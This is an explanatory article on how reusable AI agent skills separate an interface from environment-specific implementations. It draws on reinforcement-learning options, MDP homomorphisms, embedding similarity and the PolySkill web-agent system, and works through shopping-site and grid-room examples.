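# Reusable agent skills: separating what a skill does from how each environment carries it out

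## What is an agent skill, and where does its goal end and its implementation begin?

An agent skill is a stored, reusable procedure that an AI agent can call or read, with a stated purpose and conditions of use. These agents are programs built around a large language model that can take actions such as browsing websites, editing files, playing games or controlling robots. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes their operation as a loop. The agent receives an observation, the model reasons about it, the agent takes an action, and the action leads to a new observation. The environment is whatever the agent observes and acts on, such as a website or a game world.

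Agents usually discard the record of a task when the session ends, so they work out the same procedure again the next time. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 65 papers on agent skills, gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed one kind of bug a hundred times and treats the next case as new. Saving the procedure can avoid this repetition, but a procedure saved in one environment often breaks in another. Some researchers therefore store what a skill achieves separately from the steps that achieve it.

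### One kettle, two shops

Suppose a user asks an agent to put a steel kettle costing at most £40 into the basket of an online shop, shop A. The shop's website is the environment. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a paper on web agents that build their own skills, lists what such an agent observes: a screenshot, part of the page's underlying structure and the web address. Its primitive actions, the smallest steps the environment accepts, are click, type, scroll and wait. A trajectory is the record of everything the agent observed and did during one attempt. With the observations left out, a successful trajectory on shop A might read:

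1. Click the element `search-box`.
2. Type "steel kettle".
3. Click `search-button`.
4. Click the third product in the list.
5. Click `add-to-basket`.

The crudest skill replays this list. On shop B it fails at step 1, because shop B hides its search box behind a magnifying-glass icon, so the page has no element called `search-box`. The agent gets an error and can react to it. Step 4 is more dangerous because it can go wrong without an error. If someone repairs the other steps by hand, and shop B happens to fill its first three places with advertisements, the agent clicks the third product and the user gets the wrong item, such as a toaster.

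Two separate changes improve the list. One replaces recorded values with inputs: "steel kettle" becomes a query, and "the third product" becomes the first product that matches the query and costs no more than a given limit. The skill can now buy toasters on purpose, but still only on shop A. The other change splits the procedure into an interface and its implementations. The interface sets out what the skill achieves and what inputs it takes, and leaves out how:

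- **Name:** `put_in_basket`
- **Inputs:** a product query and a maximum price
- **Condition for starting:** a page of the shop is open and no pop-up covers it
- **Intended result:** the basket holds one more item, which matches the query and costs no more than the maximum price

An implementation is the concrete steps that reach this result in one environment, and each shop needs its own.

| Stage | Shop A | Shop B |
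|---|---|---|
| Search | Click `search-box`, type the query, click `search-button` | Click the magnifying-glass icon, type the query, press Enter |
| Choose | Click the first listing that fits the query and the price | Skip listings marked "sponsored", then do the same |
| Add | Click `add-to-basket` | Pick a colour, then click `buy` |

A rough rule for drawing the line follows from this. Whatever has to change between shop A and shop B belongs to the implementation, and whatever a caller can rely on in both belongs to the interface. The line therefore depends on which environments one compares. If every shop had a visible search box, "type the query into the search box" could move up into the interface. A shop that sells only by auction has no basket, and `put_in_basket` has no implementation there at all. (Whether two environments share enough structure for one skill to serve both is a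 question with formal tests of its own.)

The wording of a single step also affects where the goal ends and the implementation begins. Jiang and colleagues expect "fill in the departure field" to outlast "click the element with id=departure-input" when a travel site changes its pages. In the first wording, "the departure field" is a placeholder that must be connected to an actual element on the current page, a step called binding. In *SCAFFOLD*, a skill's inputs can include ordinary-language descriptions of page elements, which a model that handles both images and text matches to the page while the skill runs. This lets an agent leave part of shop B's implementation until it gets there, though the model may match a description to the wrong element.

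Object-oriented programming has long had terms for this split. A class is a template that groups data with the functions that work on it, called methods. An abstract class gives the names and inputs of some methods without their contents, and a subclass supplies the contents. Here `Shop` would be the abstract class, with `ShopA` and `ShopB` as subclasses. Polymorphism means that a caller can write the same line, `shop.put_in_basket("steel kettle", 40)`, whichever shop is open, and the computer runs that shop's version. This helps more as procedures get longer, because a routine that buys a kettle, then a toaster, then checks out needs to be written only once, using the abstract methods. *PolySkill* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave web agents this arrangement, with an abstract shopping class and subclasses for Amazon and Target.

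### Options and the four-part skill

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, had a definition of a multi-step action long before language models could use one. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, called it an option. Their setting is a Markov decision process: at each time step the agent perceives a state, picks a primitive action, and receives a reward and a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

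- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- π, the policy, gives the probability of each action in each state.
- β, the termination condition, gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

The agent starts in a state in I, takes an action drawn from π, and in each new state either stops, with probability given by β, or takes another action. Sutton and colleagues use the example of opening a door. The initiation set restricts the option to states with a door present, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends once the door is open. A primitive action is an option that always stops after one step, so the same planning methods cover single clicks and long procedures. If β depends only on the current state, an option cannot time out, because the state doesn't include a count of the steps so far.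 Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow "semi-Markov" options, whose choices may depend on everything since the option began, which permits rules such as "give up after ten clicks".

The triple contains no goal separate from the steps. The policy is a function over one environment's states and actions, so searching on shop B is a different option from searching on shop A. β doesn't mark success either. In Sutton and colleagues' example of a robot docking with its battery charger, the option ends when the robot has docked or when the charger is out of sight.

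Jiang and colleagues define an agentic skill with four parts, S = (C, π, T, R):

- C, the applicability condition, takes the current observation and goal and returns 1 if the skill suits them, 0 if not.
- π, the policy, maps the observation and the history so far to a primitive action or to another skill. It may consist of written instructions, code, a trained network or a mixture.
- T, the termination condition, takes the observation, history and goal and returns 1 when the skill has finished, successfully or not.
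- R, the callable interface, holds the skill's name, its parameters and the type of value it returns.

C corresponds to an option's initiation set and T to its termination condition. Jiang and colleagues justify the list by describing what would be lost without each component. Without C, an agent cannot tell when to use the skill; without T, a caller cannot tell when to resume; without π, the skill is only a label. R is new because it lets an agent, another skill or an outside program call a skill by name and pass it arguments, whereas in reinforcement learning a higher-level policy picks among options implicitly.

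R specifies the name and inputs of `put_in_basket`, but not the intended result. Two functions can share a name, parameters and return type while one buys the cheapest matching kettle and the other buys the most expensive. Other definitions from 2026 differ on whether they include the intended result. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill by six parts, including its intended effects. *SCAFFOLD* attaches postconditions, which are statements about the page that a language model can check after the skill has run. The three-part definition by Zhou and colleagues reads more like a list of a folder's contents.

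| Definition | When it may start | What it does | When it stops | How to call it | What should result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton and colleagues | Initiation set | Policy | Termination condition | None | None |
| Jiang and colleagues | Applicability condition | Policy | Termination condition | Name, parameters, return type | None |
| Badhe and colleagues | Activation condition, constraints | Instructions, tools, policy | None | None | Intended effects |
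| *SCAFFOLD* | Preconditions | Program | None | Description, typed parameters | Postconditions |
| Zhou and colleagues | Applicability conditions | Instruction document, resources | None | None | None |

The last column matters most for reuse across environments, because it is what lets anyone check that two implementations do the same job.

A skill also differs from a tool, though the distinction can be subtle. Badhe and colleagues count a plain web-search function as a tool. They count a wrapper around it as a skill if the wrapper inspects error codes, falls back to an archived copy when a page times out, and then extracts the contents, because the wrapper contains the procedure for using the tool.

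### From options to Voyager to SKILL.md

Planning researchers have worked with multi-step actions since the early 1970s, and options gave the idea its standard mathematical form in 1999. Language-model agents came to it differently. Badhe and colleagues describe how researchers first prompted models to reason in several steps, then had them issue single tool calls, then gave them programs and persistent memory, as in the Minecraft agent Voyager (2023). Web agents followed, storing written workflows at first and code later. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic introduced Agent Skills, a folder format centred on a file called SKILL.md, and in December it published the format as an open standard. By August 2026, both Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex supported skills, according to *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

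*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) contains most of the parts that later systems rearrange. GPT-4 proposed a task, wrote a program for it, ran the program in the game, and revised it using error messages and feedback. A second GPT-4 instance judged whether the program had done the job. If it had, the program entered the skill library, the collection of skills the agent can draw on. If the program still failed after four rounds, the agent moved on to another task. For each new task, the agent retrieved from the library the five programs whose descriptions were closest to its current plan and situation.

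To test reuse, Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a fresh world and set four unseen tasks, such as crafting a compass. With its library, the agent succeeded in all three attempts at every task, after 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average. Without the library, it needed 26 to 36 rounds and made the diamond pickaxe in only two of three attempts. The samples are small, but the agent did better with the library on all four tasks. The new world had different terrain but the same rules, and the agent controlled it through the same programming commands, so the test doesn't show whether the skills would work in an environment with different rules or controls.

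Voyager's skills are code skills, which are programs. A code skill gives the same output for the same input, and programmers can test it like other software, but it tends to break when the page or the underlying commands change. A text skill is a set of written instructions that the model interprets. It is easy to write and inspect, but the model can misread it, and it is hard to test.

A SKILL.md package can hold both a skill's goal and its implementation. According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill is a folder containing at least the file SKILL.md. This file opens with a header that must give the skill's name, in up to 64 characters, and describe what it does and when to use it, in up to 1,024 characters. Instructions follow in any format. Optional subfolders hold scripts, reference documents and other files. At startup, agents load the name and description of every installed skill,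 which take up about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per skill. They load the full instructions when a task calls for the skill, and the remaining files only when needed. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) illustrates the combination of goal and implementation with a skill for PDF forms. The skill includes a script that lists a form's fields without the model having to read either the script or the form.

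The kettle skill fits this format easily. A folder called `put-in-basket` could keep the interface in SKILL.md and the steps for each shop in `references/shop-a.md` and `references/shop-b.md`, and an agent on shop B would open only the second. But the format does not require this separation. The header has no required field for inputs, starting conditions or intended results, and a skill with shop A's five clicks pasted into the body is also valid. Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, examined 238 SKILL.md files from widely used repositories and found that over 99% broke at least one common piece of authoring advice. The figure is so high partly because they checked for 26 kinds of lapse, some as minor as excess length, and it does not measure how much any of them harms an agent. Still, it suggests that a reader cannot assume any particular structure inside a SKILL.md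 file.

### What "semantic similarity" measures

Voyager's retrieval step relied on text embeddings, and so do many later systems. An embedding model, or encoder, turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers, and tends to place texts of related meaning in similar directions. Cosine similarity compares two such vectors by the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

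The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For the vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1), this gives 4/5, or 0.8. The value ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the vectors point the same way.

The meaning of a cosine similarity of 0.8 depends on the encoder. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six encoders with human ratings of sentence pairs on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 under one encoder and 0.189 under another. The encoders' rankings of the pairs matched the human rankings fairly well, so cosine can be used to rank candidates, but a fixed cut-off is much less reliable.

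Papers on skills routinely call this measure "semantic similarity". *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) uses "semantic" search to mean search by embedding, and *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) uses "semantic similarity" for the cosine between skill descriptions and descriptions of occupational tasks. The measure works for finding skills on the right subject, and the first paper found that it greatly outperformed keyword search. But it measures how close two texts are, and small changes of wording can reverse a meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two nearly identical sentences about grant funding with a cosine of 0.96, which rose to 0.98 when one of them was negated. That is one example, but *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) treats insensitivity to negation as a general weakness of embedding models.

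The important distinction for skills is between surface similarity (similar wording, page layout or action sequence) and functional equivalence (the same effect under the same conditions). "Put the kettle in the basket" and "take the kettle out of the basket" have similar wording but opposite effects. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) uses embeddings to find candidate skills for a task, but warns that cosine similarity alone cannot determine whether one skill can replace another or has to run before it.

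Guan and colleagues found little overlap between the two notions when they checked that the tasks in their benchmark drew on recurring skills. They matched skills first by a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, and then by asking a language model, Gemma-3-12B, whether two skills were functionally equivalent. The Jaccard index of the two sets of matches was 0.180, meaning that fewer than one in five of the matches found by either method were found by both. Neither method is a gold standard, and given Tacheny's results, a different encoder or cut-off might have changed the overlap. Still, a library that merges or swaps skills based on one of these measures would make very different choices under the other.

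## When do two environments share enough structure for a skill to carry over?

`put_in_basket` works on two shops because someone wrote an implementation for each. Whether the steps for shop A have a counterpart on shop B depends on how the two sites respond to actions. Reinforcement learning has an exact test for whether such a counterpart exists, which is easiest to follow in an environment much smaller than a shop.

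Sutton and colleagues defined options in the setting of a Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the average reward for taking a in s. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The value of a state under a policy is the average discounted total reward that the agent collects from there on. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state.

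### Two rooms and a mirror

Take a room of four squares with a door in one corner, and a second room that is its mirror image:

| | Room 1, left | Room 1, right | Room 2, left | Room 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Door | A | A′ | Door′ |
| Bottom | B | C | C′ | B′ |

A robot can go up, down, left or right. A move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. It also stays put if it walks into a wall. Reaching the door earns a reward of 1, and after that every action leaves the robot at the door and earns nothing.

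Ravindran and Barto, in *Relativized Options*, published in 2003, compare such environments by means of an MDP homomorphism. This is a pair of maps from one MDP onto another. The map f sends each state s to a state f(s). The map gₛ sends each action available in s to an action available in f(s), and the subscript means that this translation of actions may differ from state to state. The maps must satisfy two conditions, in which P′ and R′ belong to the target MDP:

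- **Transitions:** P′(f(s), gₛ(a), f(s′)) = Σ P(s, a, s″), where the sum covers every state s″ with f(s″) = f(s′)
- **Rewards:** R′(f(s), gₛ(a)) = R(s, a)

To go from Room 1 to Room 2, let f send each square to its mirror image (A to A′, and so on), and let g swap left with right while keeping up and down. Each square has only one counterpart, so the sum has a single term. The moves that lead somewhere are:

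| Room 1 | Leads to | Average reward | Room 2 | Leads to | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | Door | 0.9 | A′, right | Door′ | 0.9 |
| A, down | C | 0 | A′, down | C′ | 0 |
| B, up | Door | 0.9 | B′, up | Door′ | 0.9 |
| B, right | C | 0 | B′, left | C′ | 0 |
| C, up | A | 0 | C′, up | A′ | 0 |
| C, left | B | 0 | C′, right | B′ | 0 |

Every move in the table succeeds with probability 0.9 in both rooms. The ten remaining state-action pairs, six that run into a wall and four that start at the door, also match, so both conditions hold.

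If the squares are still mirrored but the actions are not translated, the pair (A, left) corresponds to (A′, left), which runs into a wall. A robot that learned to go left at A and does the same at A′ therefore never gets out. The probability of reaching the door and the reward are both 0 instead of 0.9, so both conditions fail.

"Go towards the door" carries over because it describes an action in a third, smaller MDP with three states (at the door, next to the door, and in the far corner) and three actions ("towards", "away" and "bump"). Room 1 maps onto this MDP if A and B both count as "next to the door", and left in A and up in B both count as "towards". Here g has to depend on the state. From C, both up and left count as "towards". Going up from C leads to A with probability 0.9 and to B with probability 0, so the sum in the transition condition gives the required 0.9 for "next to the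 door". Room 2 maps onto the same three states.

Ravindran and Barto use the term lifting for turning a policy for the small MDP into a policy for each room. The robot finds the small-MDP state that matches its square, looks up the action there, and picks with equal probability among the real actions that translate to it. From C, it therefore goes up half the time and left half the time. Ravindran and Barto proved that lifting an optimal policy always gives an optimal policy. For skills, the three-state MDP serves as the interface, and mapping actions back through gₛ gives the implementation.

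Two places can have much more in common if an action in one can be matched to a different action in the other. An older notion, bisimulation, treats two states as equivalent only if the same action has the same effect in both. According to *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), a homomorphism reduces to bisimulation when actions have to keep their labels. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, tried both notions on a cross-shaped grid of 25 squares with a reward at the centre. No two squares were equivalent with labels fixed, but when actions could match other actions and some error was allowed, the procedure settled at six or seven groups, close to the seven given by sorting the squares by distance from the centre.

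### One policy for many rooms

Whole environments rarely match, but the conditions only need to hold in the region where the skill runs. Ravindran and Barto give the example of a building with five rooms off a corridor, where an agent must collect an object from each room. No useful homomorphism simplifies the entire task, but the five subtasks of fetching an object and leaving the room are rotations and reflections of one another. Similarly, shops A and B can have different account pages and returns policies and still share the part that `put_in_basket` needs.

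A relativized option stores one policy, defined in a small MDP for a standard room, together with a transformation for each setting. The transformations map "east" in the standard room to west in room 3 and north in room 5.

The agent still has to work out which transformation applies. Ravindran and Barto gave it eight candidates, all the combinations of reflections and quarter-turns, each with a starting probability of 1/8. After every move, the agent multiplied each candidate's probability by how probable that move would have been in the standard room under that candidate, then rescaled the eight probabilities to add up to 1. It always acted on the most likely candidate. If each observed move has probability 0.9 under the right transformation and 0.1 under each of the other seven, the right one's probability rises from 0.125 to 0.56 after one move and to 0.92 after two.

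Over 100 runs, at three levels of randomness in the moves, this agent learned about as fast as one that had the correct transformations from the start. In room 5 the correct candidate typically reached a probability of 1.0 by the tenth update. An agent with only primitive actions did not begin to improve until after 30,000 iterations. Ravindran and Barto call the building contrived and note that a wrong first guess in it carries no heavy penalty.

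The other test, a video-game world of four rooms, was harder. Robots wandered the rooms, and a "delayer" robot chased the agent and held it still. The stored policy came from a symmetric room with one delayer. None of the four rooms matched that room exactly, and one had no delayer. The agent had 40 candidate ways to apply the policy, each combining an orientation of the room with a guess about which robot was the delayer.

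Ravindran and Barto had to fix two problems. Even the right candidate sometimes implied that a move the agent had just made was impossible, which set its probability to zero for good, so they set a minimum of 0.01 for the figures. A fixed policy also performed very poorly, so they let the agent keep revising it. With both changes, averaged over 10 runs, the agent improved faster at first than one learning four separate options from scratch, but ended up worse. This result is fairly typical of reuse under a loose match. Ravindran and Barto suggest giving the agent a fresh copy of the option to retrain in places where the shared one fails, though they did not test it.

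Konidaris and Barto, in *Building Portable Options*, avoid the search for a transformation by changing what the option observes. They train it in "agent-space", a set of features that are present in every task and keep the same meaning, rather than in the states of one task. In the mirrored rooms, "door one step to my left" would be such a feature if the robot had the right sensor and turned to face the door before moving. The policy "turn to the door, step forward" would then need no translation. In their experiments, agent-space options worked best when combined with options learned in the task's own state space.

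Agent-centred features leave out information. *Learning Portable Representations* describes a robot's sensors as a "portable, lossy, egocentric" view of the state. An option that relies on these sensors can't distinguish two places that produce the same readings, even if the door in only one of them leads to a cupboard. Someone also has to find features that keep their meaning across environments. A label such as "search field" might work on most shopping sites, but websites aren't required to use it correctly.

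### What a caller needs to know

A homomorphism matches two environments move by move. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) works out exactly how much information an agent needs to use skills in sequence, which is less than a homomorphism requires.

Konidaris and colleagues ask whether an agent can carry out a sequence of options with certainty. Suppose it starts somewhere in a set of states Z and plans to run option 1 and then option 2. It can definitely start option 1 if and only if every state in Z belongs to that option's initiation set. It can definitely go on to option 2 if and only if every state in which option 1 might end belongs to option 2's initiation set. The same check repeats along a plan of any length. For each skill, the agent therefore needs to know the precondition (where it can start) and what they call the image (where it can end up,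 given where it started), but not the steps in between. They proved that the precondition and image are sufficient. Both are also necessary, because the check is an if-and-only-if, and any correct alternative must express the same facts.

This is the strongest argument for putting intended results into an interface, and it exposes a gap in the `put_in_basket` interface. That skill can start only when no pop-up covers the page, but its intended result covers only the basket. Suppose shop B shows an insurance pop-up whenever an item is added to the basket. An agent that adds a kettle and then a toaster fails on the toaster because the pop-up is still open, although the first call did everything the interface lists. The intended result must also include "no pop-up covers the page", and shop B's implementation must close the pop-up.

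A skill's image, the set of states it can end in from given starting states, can be arbitrarily hard to describe, because in principle the skill could send every starting state somewhere different. It is easy to describe when the skill ends in the same small set of states wherever it starts, because one description of the effect is then enough. Konidaris and colleagues give "walk through the door you are facing" as a skill that doesn't meet this condition, since its result depends on the door. They split it into one skill per door. A browser's "back" button has the same problem. For robots that work among many objects, they also list the variables that each skill changes, and all other variables stay the same. A shop's interface could likewise record that adding a kettle to the basket does not change the delivery address.

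Planning languages have long used this format. In STRIPS-style planning, the operator OpenDoor(X) has the preconditions that door X is closed and unlocked, and its effect is that X is no longer closed. Replacing X with a particular door is a form of binding.

Very different environments can become the same problem. Konidaris and colleagues describe a robot that must fetch a key and open a lock in a small grid, in a much larger grid, and in a real room with cameras and motors. Given skills for approaching the key and the lock, picking up the key, and using it, all three come down to four yes-or-no facts: whether the robot is near the key, is next to the lock, holds the key, and has opened the lock. The difficulty moves to building the skills and the tests that determine from raw sensor data whether, say, the robot is near the key. Those tests differ between environments even when the facts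 have the same names. For skills that sometimes fail, Konidaris and colleagues replace the sets of states used in the certainty version with probability distributions, which let a planner compute a plan's chance of success and expected reward.

### How much an approximate match costs

Exact homomorphisms are brittle. As Taylor and colleagues point out, a slight change in a probability or a reward is enough to make two equivalent state-action pairs distinct. Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, therefore let the conditions hold only roughly and bounded the resulting loss. Three quantities enter the bound:

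- Kᵣ is the largest gap, over all state-action pairs, between the real reward and the reward in the simplified model.
- Kₚ is the largest gap in transition probabilities. For each pair, one adds up the absolute differences over all the states of the model, and Kₚ is the biggest of these totals.
- δ is the highest reward in the model minus the lowest.

If the agent lifts a policy that is optimal in the model, its shortfall from the true optimum, in any state, is at most

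2/(1 − γ) × (Kᵣ + γ/(1 − γ) × δ × Kₚ/2)

Suppose Room 2 has a slippery floor where moves succeed with probability 0.8, but the robot plans with Room 1's probability of 0.9. The average reward for stepping through the door differs by 0.1, so Kᵣ = 0.1. The robot's model puts the chance of moving 0.1 too high and the chance of staying put 0.1 too low, and these errors add up to Kₚ = 0.2. Rewards in the model run from 0 to 0.9, so δ = 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 20 × (0.1 + 9 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 18.2.

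That figure is uninformative, because the robot can earn at most 1 in total. The actual loss is zero, since heading for the door is still the best action on a slippery floor. Ravindran and Barto note that an optimal policy depends only on which action ranks highest in each state, so a model with the wrong values can still produce one if it ranks the actions correctly. The bound also requires γ to be below 1, as the loss can otherwise be unlimited. Someone must already have the maps f and g, and must know the worst-case gaps over every state and action. Ravindran and Barto add that an approximate homomorphism exists between any two MDPs, so the existence of a map is uninformative until one knows how large the gaps are.

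Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, bound the loss through a distance d between a state in one MDP and a state in another. The distance adds the gap in immediate reward to the discounted cost of turning one set of next-state probabilities into the other, and takes the worst action. If an agent moves a policy from a source MDP to a target MDP by way of a state map, its loss in the target is at most

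2/(1 − γ) × (largest d between matched states) + (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) × (the policy's loss in the source)

The second term allows for a skill that was imperfect to begin with, as most are. The basic version assumes that both environments have the same actions, so it would compare "left" with "left". Tao and colleagues extend it to environments with different actions, if the agent translates each action to its closest counterpart. In tests on random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, 100 for each of nine values of γ, their bound always held, while an earlier measure of similarity failed to bound the loss. But their bound also grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

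Distances of this kind can still help choose what to reuse. Castro and Precup (2010), in *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, used them to decide which actions to copy from a small task to a large one. They found the standard distance too pessimistic, and loosening it improved transfer. Copying multi-step actions also worked better than copying primitive actions alone, which is encouraging for reusing skills.

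### Looking alike and working alike

All of these tests concern functional equivalence, and none of them takes any account of surface similarity. The two can come apart in both directions:

| | Same effect under the same conditions | Different effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks similar** | "Add to basket" buttons on two shops that run the same shop software | A "Continue" button that leads to delivery options on one shop and places the order on another |
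| **Looks different** | Clicking `search-button` on shop A, and pressing Enter in the field behind shop B's magnifying glass | Searching for a kettle, and cancelling an order |

Judging by resemblance gives the right answer in the top-left and bottom-right cells. In the bottom-left cell, it makes the agent miss a chance to reuse a skill, which wastes time. The top-right cell is dangerous because the agent reuses a skill that does something else. Which column a pair belongs in also depends on the task. Two checkout buttons are equivalent for someone who just wants a kettle, but not for someone who minds that one also signs them up for a newsletter. In an MDP, the reward function captures this difference, and Ravindran and Barto choose a separate one for each task.

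Guan and colleagues found little overlap between matches by embedding and matches by a functional-equivalence judge, which suggests that the two off-diagonal cells contain many cases. Yet under either measure, skills recurred more often in their task sequences than in shuffled ones. With the functional judge, the previous five tasks covered 25.7% of the skills a task needed, against 20.4% after shuffling. So a crude measure can be good enough to support a claim about averages and still be a poor basis for deciding whether one particular skill can replace another.

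Language-model agents would do better to check the conditions directly, but they normally can't, because a website does not publish its transition probabilities and much of its state, such as stock levels and the user's history, is hidden on a server. Estimating the probabilities by trial is infeasible for any large environment. Tao and colleagues derive how many samples of each state-action pair are enough to estimate their distance between environments. For two four-square rooms, with γ = 0.9, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 19 million samples per state-action pair. That is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer would probably be enough, but a shop has far more than four states, and an agent cannot place an order a thousand times to see what happens.

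The form of the information is another obstacle. Jiang and colleagues point out that STRIPS-style planning assumes a symbolic state, in which "the door is unlocked" is either true or false, whereas language-model skills act on observations in natural language. The model itself usually has to determine whether a given page counts as "a product page with no pop-up".

An agent can borrow the easy part of Ravindran and Barto's method by trying a harmless step, such as opening shop B's magnifying glass, and seeing whether the result fits. This works when there are few candidates and a wrong guess does no damage. Otherwise, the agent relies on descriptions. In *Skill-Pro* (2026), a system whose skills have the same three parts as options, the activation condition describes in writing when the skill applies, and the agent uses this description to select a skill based on its current state or history.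 A skill for shop A described as "use on the checkout page to continue to delivery" therefore looks just as suitable on the shop where "Continue" places the order.

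## How does an abstract class let a web agent reuse skills on another site?

In the kettle example, a person wrote the interface of `put_in_basket` and the steps for each shop. In the PolySkill system, which Yu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, the agent writes both from its own successful attempts. On a site it has never visited, the agent uses the site's category to decide which interface applies. All shops share one abstract class, and code-hosting platforms such as GitHub and GitLab share another.

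Yu and colleagues wanted to improve on two systems from 2025. Agent Skill Induction (ASI), described in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, turns successful trajectories into functions and keeps those that pass a check. SkillWeaver has an agent set itself practice tasks on a site and writes functions from the results. When Yu and colleagues tested both on unfamiliar websites, the agents used fewer than 9% of ASI's skills and fewer than 3% of SkillWeaver's. SkillWeaver's functions, for example, located buttons and fields with code that worked on only one site.

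### One list of methods, many shops

Suppose an agent with an empty skill library starts on Amazon and successfully searches for a product using primitive actions. A language model then reads the trajectory and writes reusable functions from it. Because Amazon is the agent's first shop, the model starts by creating an abstract class, `AbstractShoppingSite`. It then writes a subclass, `AmazonWebsite`, with the steps for searching on Amazon: click the search box, fill in the query, and press Enter. For each later Amazon skill, the model likewise adds the signature (the method's name and inputs) to the abstract class before writing the steps in the subclass.

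When the agent first visits Walmart, it recognises a shop and retrieves the abstract class. At that point it has the following:

| Method | `AbstractShoppingSite` | `AmazonWebsite` | Walmart, first visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_product` | Name and inputs | Steps for Amazon | Nothing yet |
| `add_to_cart` | Name and inputs | Steps for Amazon | Nothing yet |
| `checkout` | Name and inputs | Steps for Amazon | Nothing yet |
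| `find_and_purchase` | Calls the three methods above | Inherited | Inherited, but not yet usable |

The last row is a composite skill, one that calls other skills. The model writes it once, using the abstract methods, and it then works on any shop that implements the three methods it calls. The gaps in the last column show that the agent still has to learn how to search and fill a basket on Walmart, so it doesn't have to try actions at random. After its first successful search there, it creates `WalmartWebsite` and fills in `search_product`.

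So the second shop inherits a list of skills to implement and some composite skills, but no working steps. This is less than "transfer" suggests, though it may still save the agent a lot of exploring.

An incomplete subclass can also fail silently. In the example on Yu and colleagues' code page, the abstract methods are ordinary Python methods with empty bodies. A subclass without its own `checkout` would inherit the empty one, which does nothing and raises no error. A composite skill could then run to the end on Walmart without buying anything, and the agent would find out only by looking at the page. If the methods were formally declared abstract, Python would raise an error when the program tried to create an incomplete `WalmartWebsite` object. That would be safer, but the agent couldn't use the search method until it had worked out all the others.

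The first shop strongly influences the class. Several of the Amazon tasks in Yu and colleagues' experiments ask for products eligible for Prime shipping, while the Target tasks ask for same-day delivery or order pickup. If the model wrote `search_product(query, prime_only)` after a few Amazon tasks, the Target implementation would inherit an input that has no meaning there. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a robust class often requires several successful trajectories across similar sites, and that if the first abstraction captures a superficial similarity, every later implementation inherits the mistake.

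### What the system verifies

The algorithm works through a sequence of tasks with a library that starts empty. For each task:

1. The agent attempts the task, choosing at each step among the primitive actions and all the skills in the library.
2. A language model acting as judge reads the trajectory and the instruction, and returns success or failure.
3. After a success, the model writes new skills from the trajectory and the existing library, and the system adds them. After a failure, the library stays as it was.

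The judge therefore checks the trajectory before any skill exists. Yu and colleagues also describe a second check, taken from ASI, in which the agent repeats the task with the new skill and keeps the skill only if the attempt succeeds. Their pseudocode omits this check and adds new skills immediately. The token counts they report fit the pseudocode better. On Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, GPT-4.1 used about 5,000 tokens per task for verification and nearly 50,000 for carrying out the task. A full second attempt would probably use more than 5,000.

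A correct trajectory can still yield a faulty function, for instance if the model replaces the wrong value with an input. Repeating the task would catch many such errors. But checking the trajectory and repeating the task both happen on the site where the skill originated, so neither tests the abstract signature. `AbstractShoppingSite` is first tested when the agent tries to implement it on a second shop.

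Building the library also costs more than it saves at first:

| Tokens per task | Choosing actions | Verification | Writing skills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-skill baseline | 55,367 | – | – | 55,367 |
| ASI | 53,841 | 4,674 | 5,773 | 64,288 |
| PolySkill | 49,710 | 4,963 | 8,476 | 63,150 |

PolySkill saves about 5,700 tokens per task on choosing actions but uses about 13,400 extra on other steps, so each task takes about 7,800 more tokens than it would without skills. If the agent stopped learning and kept the same saving, two later tasks would save more than enough tokens to offset the increase from each task spent building the library. An agent that keeps updating its library also keeps using tokens on verification.

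### Three ways to count reuse

A success rate cannot reveal whether an agent succeeded because of its skills or by working everything out again. Yu and colleagues therefore add three measures:

- **Skill reusability** is the share of skills in the final library that the agent used in at least one test task.
- **Skill adoption rate**, which they also call task coverage, is the share of test tasks in which the agent used at least one skill.
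- **Skill compositionality** is the average number of earlier skills that each skill calls.

Suppose a library contains `search_product`, `add_to_cart`, `checkout` and `find_and_purchase`, and an agent is tested on ten tasks. The agent calls `search_product` in seven tasks, calls `find_and_purchase` in two of those seven, and never calls the other two skills directly. Counting only direct calls, reusability is 2/4, or 50%, and the adoption rate is 7/10, or 70%. Compositionality is 3/4, or 0.75, because one of the four skills, `find_and_purchase`, calls the other three.

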